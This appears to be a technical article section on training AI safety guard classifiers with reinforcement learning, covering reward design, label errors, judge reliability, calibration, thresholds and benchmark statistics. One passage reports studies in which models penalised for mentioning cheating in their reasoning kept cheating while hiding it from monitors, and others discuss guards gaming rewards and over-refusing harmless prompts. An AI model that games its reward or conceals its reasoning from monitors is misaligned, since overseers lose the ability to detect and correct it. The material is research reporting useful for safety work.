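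Shortcuts are harder to remove than random guesses. If 90% of the training prompts that contain "blow up" are unsafe, a guard that flags them all gets an average reward on those prompts only 0.1 lower than one that reasons perfectly. It wrongly flags the safe 10%, which includes the film-maker's request about the fake hospital.

This is a reason to reward the category as well as the label, as Li and colleagues do. But safe content always has the category "not applicable", so a guard that guesses "safe" correctly gets the category right too. On unsafe content, the right label with the wrong category still earns half the points if label and category have equal weight. A guard that guesses "unsafe" half the time and then picks one of 20 categories at random would earn 0.26 on average. In the example above, unsound rollouts would then collect about 15% of the total reward, compared with 25% when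 only the label is rewarded.

Giving no points unless both answers are right would reduce that share to under 2%, but more groups would contain no rewarded rollout to learn from. Neither version does much to discourage reliance on keywords, because a guard that reacts to "blow up" will usually name the right category for real threats. Li and colleagues' full recipe had almost the same safety accuracy as a version without the category reward or the cold start, so there is little sign that naming categories improved the safety verdicts.

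### Labels with consistent errors

A classifier that reasons perfectly still loses reward when the stored label is wrong. Ferrao and colleagues collected new human labels for WildGuardMix prompts, and these matched the original labels for only about 72% of the prompts. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, so the dataset as a whole probably has far fewer disputed labels. The new labels are also fallible. When several annotators labelled the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was safe or harmful was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa.

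Among adversarial prompts, which often hide a harmful goal behind an innocent story, 18.7% had an original label of "safe" and a new label of "harmful", compared with 7.0% of other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguises misled automated labelling more often than they misled people.

Random label errors mostly weaken the training signal. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the correct verdict gets an average reward of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so RL still favours the correct verdict.

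Consistent labeling errors can make RL reward the wrong decision. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful requests with a fictional cover story, and 70 of them are labeled "safe". If the guard can't tell those 70 from the other 30, answering "safe" earns an average reward of 0.7 and answering "unsafe" earns 0.3. RL then teaches the guard to label all 100 "safe". It also reinforces reasoning that the fiction makes a request harmless, and discourages reasoning that the fiction is a cover for a harmful request.

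A classifier trained by imitation learns the same wrong verdict but still gives "unsafe" a probability of about 0.3, whereas training with the accuracy reward reduces that probability towards zero. After imitation, a developer could still catch these requests by blocking any that the classifier gives at least a 0.3 probability of being unsafe.

Wrong labels cause a further problem in reasoning distillation. If a disguised bomb request is mislabeled as harmless, a teacher model that has to justify the label may generate an argument for it, and the student then learns to reproduce that argument.

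RL handles wrong labels better than SFT only when they are isolated and none of the guard's rollouts agree with them. GRPO gets no training signal from those items, while SFT trains the guard strongly towards the wrong label. No experiment here shows which method wrong labels harm more overall, because Ferrao and colleagues compared the original and new labels for distillation but not for GRPO.

Developers can have people recheck labels before RL begins, starting with the kinds of prompt on which the guard and the labels often disagree. Collecting several opinions per item also helps find disputed cases. However, if the reward for a verdict is the share of annotators who agree with it, the guard would still do best by always giving the majority verdict, so training would not preserve its uncertainty. Developers could instead give disputed items less weight or add a reward for well-calibrated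 confidence.

### How reliable are judge models?

A reward that scores explanations usually needs another language model as a judge, which also makes mistakes. To test Gemma-3-27B, the judge in their intent reward, Ferrao and colleagues had a domain expert and a second person assess 100 of the comparisons it had judged between a generated intent and a human one. The table shows how often each pair of raters agreed on whether to reject an intent.

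| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert | 74% | 0.48 |
| Judge and second person | 66% | 0.32 |
| Expert and second person | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge and the expert would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. The judge was less reliable than a second person, though the two people also disagreed on a fifth of the cases.

The sample contained 50 intents that the judge had rejected and 50 it had accepted. The reported precision and recall imply that the expert would have accepted 14 of the rejected ones and rejected 12 of the accepted ones. When the judge wrongly rejects an intent, the guard loses at least 80% of the GRPO reward it should have received, because the intent score is 0.1 instead of 0.5 or 1.

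A rollout with the wrong label gets no reward regardless of the judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes can only misrank rollouts with the right label. This limit may be why adding the intent and length scores still raised average F1.

The judge's instructions also matter. In pilot runs, Ferrao and colleagues used a stricter prompt that asked for close alignment with the human description, and the judge rejected correct paraphrases more often. A guard trained with that prompt could have earned more reward by imitating the annotators' wording, without understanding users any better. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, led to worse results in the DPO experiments, so the researchers kept Gemma.

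The reliability test leaves out an important case, GRPO rollouts, because its 100 intents came from the DPO experiments. RL makes outputs more common when the judge scores them highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A judge that is correct on 74% of ordinary outputs may therefore be less reliable on the outputs that RL has selected.

### Rewarding GuardAdvisor's explanations

Huang and colleagues first tried a simpler reward for GuardAdvisor, the guard that adds its advice to a user's prompt, based on keywords in the guard's output. The reward came close to its maximum within the first six training steps. In one example, a user wanted to find places that sold alcohol without checking ID. The guard called the request harmless and then explained why it was harmful. The output still scored well because it contained the expected label.

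A judge model that scores each output 1 or 0 replaced the keyword reward. An output earns a 1 only if it contains exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation fits both the label and a reference explanation. The judge's reward rose more slowly than the keyword reward.

Huang and colleagues also used separate data for imitation and RL. If the RL stage reused examples from imitation, the guard could earn reward by recalling memorised answers, and the training reward would overstate how well it judged new requests. Accuracy on harmless test requests still fell with separate data, so they also added harmless datasets that the guard had not seen.

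Their ablation study reports these accuracies, in percent. Each row adds to the previous one.

| Training | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.99 | 97.78 | 83.4 |
| RL with 1 new harmless dataset | 75.24 | 95.95 | 85.6 |
| RL with 7 new harmless datasets | 87.53 | 84.28 | 85.9 |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.08 | 85.95 | 90.5 |

Going from one new dataset to seven raised accuracy by 12.3 points on harmless inputs but lowered it by 11.7 points on harmful ones. Balancing the categories improved accuracy on both. Over the whole sequence, though, the error rate on harmful inputs rose from 2.2% to 14.1%, a large increase to accept for fewer false alarms.

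The ablation varies only which new datasets the RL stage includes and how it balances them, so it doesn't test the effect of separating imitation data from RL data. It also includes no model trained on the new datasets by imitation, so it can't rule out that more varied harmless examples would have made the SFT model less cautious too.

A language model also judged the test outputs, and it counted an answer as correct only if the explanation was consistent with the label. If that judge makes the same kinds of mistake as the one used for the reward, the test will miss them. Two people checked 128 dataset entries and found at most one error, but their check didn't measure how well the judge assesses the trained guard's outputs.

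### Too much optimisation

The longer a model trains against an imperfect score, the more the score's flaws matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and later fell.

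They described the curve for RL with a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, then approximately

true score = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws overtake that gain. The score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = α/β, when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

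Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty helped little in these experiments because it affected the true score in much the same way as stopping earlier.

A guard whose reward includes a learned judge could follow the same curve. If the reward comes only from fixed labels, the guard has no judge to exploit, but it can still learn the labels' consistent errors. A single score at the end of training can't show whether an earlier version was better.

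### What the reward leaves out

RL can also change properties that the reward ignores. Li and colleagues measured how long their guards' outputs were and how often those outputs mixed English and Chinese. One version received a reward only for the safety label and a basic format. A second version also had the category reward and the stricter format rules against mixed languages and rambling.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: words | Qwen2.5-7B: mixed | Qwen3-8B: words | Qwen3-8B: mixed |
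|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0.2% | 371 | 1.0% |
| Cold start only | 291 | 0.4% | 375 | 0.3% |
| RL, safety label and basic format | 128 | 0.1% | 1,374 | 31.6% |
| RL, category reward and stricter rules | 93 | 3.6% | 172 | 15.6% |
| Cold start, then RL with both | 34 | 0.1% | 78 | 0.04% |

With the simpler reward, Qwen3's outputs became almost four times as long, and nearly a third mixed languages. Its safety accuracy was about the same as with the stricter rules, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

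The stricter rules did not reliably fix the language mixing. Under them, Qwen3 mixed languages half as much, but Qwen2.5 mixed them much more. The imitation cold start made a clearer difference. Both models rarely mixed languages after it, and mixing stayed rare after RL with the stricter rules.

The full recipe also shortened Qwen2.5's outputs from 291 words after the cold start to 34 after RL. Li and colleagues present this as greater efficiency, and shorter outputs do take less compute. But the cold start had taught the guard to discuss each safety category in turn, and it can hardly do that in 34 words. The reward gave no points for this discussion, so the guard lost no reward by dropping it.

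GRPO's formula may contribute to both changes in length. The version that Li and colleagues used divides each rollout's update by its length, so correct answers are reinforced more per token when they are short, and wrong answers are penalised less per token when they are long. This could favour short outputs when the guard is usually right and let long ones persist when it is often wrong, but the study didn't test this explanation.

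### Penalising what the model writes

Simple rules about language and length are fairly safe because a program can check them directly. Rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning is riskier, since the model may change what it writes without changing how it decides.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) studied this in coding agents. It found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. The researchers then added such a monitor to the RL reward. With a little training, the agents became more capable and cheated less, but with too much, they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

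*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar accident in a Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to an excerpt from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

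During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheating solutions also rose by 26%, cheating it didn't mention became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the reward was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its cheating, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in cheating. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

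A guard could respond to such a penalty in the same way. Suppose a developer notices that a guard passes dangerous requests because they mention a film, and penalises reasoning that relies on the word "film". The guard could stop mentioning the film and still pass the requests. Its explanations would look better, but a reviewer could no longer use them to see what was wrong.

Ferrao, Huang and their colleagues used narrower rewards, but a consistent explanation still shows only that the guard can justify its verdict, not that the stated reason produced it. In GuardAdvisor, the stated reason can't have produced the verdict, because the label comes before the explanation.

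A developer can test a guard's explanation by changing the feature it cites. If the explanation cites the film exception as the reason the fake-hospital request passed, the developer can remove the film from the request or the exception from the policy. If the verdict stays the same, the exception probably did not determine it.

Hiding the reasoning from the reward avoids the direct pressure, but developers have to check that the training code actually hides it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the research organisation Redwood Research describes a mistake that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's argument that the model was safe did not rely much on monitoring this reasoning.

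Cheating may be becoming less common in newer models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testers need to check what the models do to confirm such a decline, since fewer mentions of cheating could also mean that models more often cheat without mentioning it.

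### Telling overfitting from a real gain

A guard's training reward can rise without its decisions getting better. To interpret the reward, it helps to also measure accuracy on two sets of new items: one with labels from the same source as the training data, and one that other people have labelled separately by applying the written policy.

| Training reward | New items, same label source | New items, separate labels | Likely explanation |
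|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The guard memorised training items |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | The guard learned the label source's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The guard makes better decisions |

On Ferrao and colleagues' difficult prompts, a guard that reproduced every original label would get a perfect reward but agree with the new annotators only about 72% of the time. A guard that matched 80% of the original labels could agree with the new annotators on as many as 92% of the prompts. RL could therefore raise the reward from 0.8 to 1 while making the guard agree with the new annotators much less often.

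Developers should also track accuracy on harmless and harmful items separately. If one rises about as much as the other falls, the guard has mostly changed how readily it flags content. This happened when Huang and colleagues went from one new dataset to seven.

If the reward uses a judge model, people should review samples of the guard's outputs from early and late in training. If the share of outputs that the judge accepts but people reject grows, that suggests the guard is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

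Data used to choose when to stop training can't also serve as an independent final test. Ferrao and colleagues chose their checkpoints using ToxicChat's training data and Aegis 2.0's validation data, then reported results on five benchmarks that included the test sets of both. The test items were new, but those two benchmarks' labels came from the same sources as the data used to choose the checkpoints. The other three benchmarks provide a more independent check.

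## Thresholds, confidence scores and speed in use

Benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does, so a guard with a higher F1 can still perform worse in deployment. Most RL-trained guards write out their reasoning, which slows them down and can make their confidence scores less useful.

### False alarms in real traffic

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A guard with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless ones, and about 47% of its flags are correct.

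A test set that is half harmful almost hides this difference:

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the test set | False alarms per million messages | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 93.8% | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| B | 90% | 0.1% | 94.7% | 999 | 47.4% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 96.0% | 29,970 | 3.1% |

Guard C has the highest F1 but raises 30 times as many false alarms as guard B. It catches 50 more harmful messages than guard B, with about 580 additional false alarms for each extra one it catches. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

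Existing guards differ in similar ways. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on six benchmarks with both safe and unsafe items, and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

| Guard | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 94.8% |
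| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (their own) | 84.9% | 87.9% |

WildGuard's average F1 is almost 7 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but it blocks more than four times as many of the harmless prompts. These prompts are deliberately confusing, so both guards would probably block a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guards on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company partnered with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are in the comparison, but states that it conducted the analysis independently. It found that some guards catch more unsafe prompts but block more safe ones, while others do the reverse. It suggests favouring low over-refusal for social platforms and creative tools, and high recall for clinical tools and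 child safety.

### Setting the threshold

A guard that gives direct verdicts has a score that developers can adjust to suit their product. If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for the tokens "unsafe" and "safe", then

P(unsafe) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

Benchmarks usually count a message as flagged if this probability exceeds 0.5. To get a false positive rate of 0.1% instead, a developer could score 10,000 harmless messages and set the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. They would then measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful messages. Small test sets are too small to measure such a low false positive rate. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts, so one false positive gives a rate of 0.4%.

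*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's guards against jailbreaks. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output guards and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed caps on false positives. One cap limited extra false positives to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own traffic, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

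A poorly placed threshold can make a good guard look weak. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 4B had the best AUPRC in the study by Lek and colleagues, at 90.5%. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it measures how well a guard ranks messages. At the 0.5 threshold, however, Qwen3Guard 4B's F1 was 69.0%, compared with 77.6% for LLaDA-Guard.

The F1 gains that developers report from RL could come from a shift in a guard's scores that makes 0.5 a better cut-off, even if the guard separates harmful from harmless messages no better than before. Choosing the best threshold for the SFT model on validation data might produce the same gain without further training.

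### Why reasoned verdicts are nearly all-or-nothing

A guard that reasons first can reach different verdicts on different attempts, but each attempt gives a score for only one line of reasoning. The guard has usually stated its conclusion before it gives the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose three in ten of a guard's attempts at the film request conclude that it is unsafe. The overall probability of an unsafe verdict is about 0.3, but any single attempt gives a score near 0.01 or 0.99. Many right and wrong verdicts have almost the same score, and no threshold can separate them. An accuracy reward can make this worse, since it favours giving the most common verdict every time.

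Averaging the scores of several attempts brings back some of the middle values. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that averaging four attempts raised recall at 90% precision by 5 points, and that using up to 32 brought no further gain. On another task, they had the guard give a first label, answer narrower questions about the content and then give a final label. Recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%.

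### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (*Reasoning's Razor*, 2025) measured how much these extreme scores matter. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data, then tested it with and without written reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses. They also tested general-purpose models that had no guard training, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For each model, they set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe items were flagged.

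*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) similarly compares a reasoning guard with LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs only labels.

| Comparison | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chegini and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 8B | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Chegini and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Na, LeanGuard against a reasoning guard | 44.8% | 10.1% |

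The first two rows are better evidence about the effect of reasoning because each compares one model with itself, whereas Na's two guards also differ in size and architecture.

In experiments by Chegini and colleagues, reasoning generally improved accuracy at the default threshold, but the fine-tuned guard wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items when it reasoned. To see where its confidence came from, they stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, given to a Llama model without guard training, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Average scores on false alarms rose in the same way.

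Even a guard with the better results would be hard to use alone on traffic where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful. At 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 10,390 messages per million, and 400 of them would be harmful.

Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but verdicts given without reasoning were still better overall. In tests of whether answers were faithful to a source text, averaging the scores from the modes with and without reasoning matched or beat the better of the two. Chegini and colleagues don't report results from averaging for safety classification.

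These experiments test the effect of reasoning, not of RL. The fine-tuned guard learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, so a reward can't have caused its low recall. An RL-trained guard that writes its reasoning first could have the same weakness, and its F1 score would not show it.

### How well calibrated guards are

Choosing a threshold requires only that the scores rank messages well. Calibration matters when a developer treats a score as a probability, for example by sending every message scored between 30% and 70% to human reviewers.

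The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, then gives 200 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured nine guards and found that each had an average ECE above 10%. The lowest averages were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. These guards had learned by imitation to give direct verdicts, so guards can be overconfident without RL or written reasoning.

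Imitation can also produce better calibration. LLaDA-Guard has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a message and compares how well it can reconstruct them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so its training signal comes from the whole message instead of one label token. *UniGuard* adds a calibration loss that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence during training.

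After training, developers can also correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant. For a guard with two labels, this doesn't change how messages rank by score, so it can't improve recall at a fixed false positive rate.

Good calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over to traffic with fewer violations. On a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. If only 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and the messages are otherwise similar, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A message would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful. A guard therefore needs to distinguish between messages that all score close to 1, but scores tend to bunch together there when the guard reasons before giving a verdict.

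### What RL does to confidence

No study appears to have measured the same guard's calibration before and after RL. The work at Meta comes closest to isolating the effect of RL at a chosen threshold. Adding RL typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points when the SFT model had trained on thousands of examples, and by less when it had trained on tens of thousands.

Liu and colleagues at Meta did not include a control model that received further SFT on the RL examples. Their results also depended heavily on the RL settings. On one task, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased recall at 90% precision from 18% to 81%.

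The clearest evidence about calibration comes from question answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares a 7-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RL on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One version received a reward only for correct answers, while the other also received one for well-calibrated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
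|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| RL, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

Ordinary RL reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because the model was right more often. Its ECE and error rate there were both 37%, as they would be for a model that always reports 100% confidence. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also finds that GRPO makes a model more confident in its wrong outputs as accuracy improves.

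The reward that fixed most of this is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If a verdict has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. The penalty has to be bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 at best, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

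Applying this reward to guards could cause two problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that RL learns only from the confidence values a model already writes. If a guard always wrote 95% or 100%, RL would have no lower value to reinforce. Written confidence is also coarse. Chegini and colleagues found that it gave zero recall at a 1% false positive rate on several safety datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

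The choice of RL algorithm also affects calibration. In a simulation in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, GRPO had an ECE of 0.24 when it divided advantages by the group standard deviation and below 0.01 when it did not. The division also made the scores worse at ranking outcomes, so rescaling them afterwards would not fully correct them.

### The cost of written reasoning

The reported costs are milliseconds per prompt:

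| Guard | Output | Time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues, SFT | Intent and label | 4.66 ms | 79.2% |
| Ferrao and colleagues, DPO | Intent and label | 5.52 ms | 81.2% |
| Ferrao and colleagues, GRPO with label and intent reward | Reasoning, intent and label | 25.28 ms | 83.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B baseline, SFT on labels | Label, about 17 tokens | 13.87 ms | 67.5% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Reasoning and label, about 260 tokens | 35.77 ms | 84.0% |

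The extra time comes from generating more text, not from RL itself. Ferrao and colleagues' DPO model is almost as fast as their SFT model because both produce output in the same form. YuFeng-XGuard's developers kept direct verdicts to avoid the extra time.

These times probably understate how long a user would wait. Writing 260 tokens in 35.77 ms is a rate of more than 7,000 tokens per second, which suggests the GPU was processing many prompts at once. A single request running at 150 tokens per second would take 1.7 seconds to produce the same output. The times are more useful for estimating capacity. On the single GPU that Liu and colleagues used for GuardReasoner, a million prompts would take about 3.9 hours without reasoning and 9.9 hours with it.

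Artificial Analysis measured waiting time more directly by sending 450 prompts to each guard one at a time. It timed most guards on the machine that ran them but reached OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so the time for OpenAI's service may include network delay.

Reasoning may also improve accuracy less than GuardReasoner's results suggest. Na trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data for one pass, with and without the reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it. GuardReasoner's label-only model of that size scored 74.71%, so a weak baseline probably accounts for much of the reported gain from reasoning.

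RL can save time when the alternative is to sample a reasoning guard repeatedly. On one task at Meta, the SFT model was right 72% of the time with one attempt and 77% with a majority vote over 32 attempts. After RL, a single attempt was right 82% of the time.

### A fast filter with a slower model behind it

A developer can save compute by running a small, fast classifier on every message and a slower guard only on the messages the classifier forwards. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and the classifier forwards 98% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. The slower guard then receives 100,880 messages, of which about 1% are harmful, compared with 0.1% originally. If it flags 92% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the system catches about 900 harmful messages with 999 false alarms, the same as guard B. If the slower guard uses ten times as much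 compute per message as the classifier, the two together use about a fifth of the compute needed to run the slower guard on everything.

The assumed 92% recall is optimistic, since the guards tested at a 1% false positive rate caught less than half of violations. The harmless messages that reach the second guard are also likely to be the hardest to classify. The second guard can't catch the 20 harmful messages that the filter missed, so the filter's threshold has to be set for high recall.

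OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall find relevant content, and the RL-trained Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI sometimes runs the review in the background so that users don't have to wait, and can still step in if the review finds unsafe content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

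Anthropic's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has a first stage that is about a third the size of the second and uses about a third of the compute. Anthropic set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when it runs alone. The whole system uses 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's previous single classifier. Adding the first stage could cut compute by at most a factor of three compared with running the second stage on everything, so other optimisations probably contributed much of the reduction.

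Another design forwards only uncertain cases. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a low-compute classifier with two thresholds, which sends messages that score between them to a language model. Widening the gap between the thresholds forwards more messages and uses more compute. The classifier needs to produce graded scores, because one whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 would forward almost nothing.

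The width of the uncertain range also has to suit the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested margins of 0.05 and 0.15 on either side of the threshold. On four of five tasks, the wider margin hardly changed F1. On toxicity, where the threshold was 0.15, the wider margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30, so most messages went to the slowest stage and latency rose from 58.6 to 74.5 ms.

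## How to judge small benchmark differences

Many of the gains reported for RL-trained guards are one or two points, measured on a few hundred to a few thousand test items. A gap that small can appear even if RL did not improve the guard. The test items may happen to suit one model, one training run may have gone unusually well, or the researchers may have published the best of several attempts.

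### A paired test on 1,000 items

A test set is a sample of the messages a guard could face, and another sample would give slightly different scores. Suppose an SFT guard and an RL guard judge the same 1,000 items:

| | RL guard right | RL guard wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT guard right | 826 | 24 | 850 |
| SFT guard wrong | 36 | 114 | 150 |
| Total | 862 | 138 | 1,000 |

The RL guard's accuracy is 1.2 points higher. Both guards are right or both are wrong on 940 items, so the gap comes entirely from the remaining 60. The RL guard is right on 36 of these and the other guard on 24.

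If the guards were equally good, each of those 60 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 60 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 24:

p = 2 × P(36 or more heads in 60 tosses) = 2 × 0.0775 = 0.155

Equally good guards would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant.

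A 95% interval gives the range of true gains that fit the data. Score each item +1 if only the RL guard is right, −1 if only the SFT guard is right, and 0 otherwise. Then:

variance = 0.036 + 0.024 − 0.012² = 0.0599

standard error = √(0.0599 / 1,000) = 0.0077, or 0.77 points

interval = 1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.77 = −0.3 to +2.7 points

RL may have made this guard slightly worse, or it may have added nearly three points.

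Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would give an interval twice as wide, from −1.9 to +4.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation because it gives a more precise estimate from the same data whenever models tend to get the same items wrong. Readers can do this calculation only if the researchers publish each model's verdicts, or at least the counts of 36 and 24.

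Those counts matter because the same 1.2-point gain can be strong or weak evidence:

| Items only one guard gets right | RL right, SFT right | 95% interval | Exact p | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16, 4 | +0.3 to +2.1 | 0.012 | 1,100 |
| 60 | 36, 24 | −0.3 to +2.7 | 0.155 | 3,300 |
| 200 | 106, 94 | −1.6 to +4.0 | 0.44 | 10,900 |

The last column answers a question for researchers planning a test. Power is the probability of getting a significant result if the gain is real. For 80% power, the number of items needed is

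n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain² = 7.85 × 0.0599 / 0.012² ≈ 3,300

With 1,000 items, the test has only about a 34% chance of detecting a real 1.2-point gain. The smallest gain it would have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.2 points.

If the counts are unavailable, a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an estimate of the variance of the paired difference. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, this variance was usually close to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of one model. At 85% accuracy that is 0.1275, about twice the variance in the example, so detecting a 1.2-point gain would take about 7,000 items. The rule may overestimate the variance here, because it comes mostly from comparisons of different models on tasks such as maths and coding, and two versions of one guard may disagree less.

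These formulas also assume that the test items are independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The same problem affects tests that pair the same content with several policies. Song and colleagues' 2,000 test cases, for example, use only 265 images, so the effective sample size is smaller than 2,000.

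### Why F1 needs a bootstrap

McNemar's test compares accuracy, but most guard papers report F1. The two can move in different directions. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items break the policy, and two different RL guards each show the 36-to-24 split against the same SFT guard:

| Guard | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70 | 80 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| RL guard X: corrects 36 false alarms, adds 24 misses | 94 | 44 | 86.2% | 74.9% |
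| RL guard Y: corrects 36 misses, adds 24 false alarms | 34 | 104 | 86.2% | 79.4% |

McNemar's test gives p = 0.155 for both RL guards, but F1 falls by 0.5 points for X and rises by 4.0 for Y. The effect of each mistake on F1 depends on the totals for the whole test set, so F1 is not an average of separate item scores and the simple standard error doesn't apply.

A paired bootstrap solves this by simulating new test sets:

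1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep both guards' verdicts on each.
2. Calculate both F1 scores on the drawn items and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

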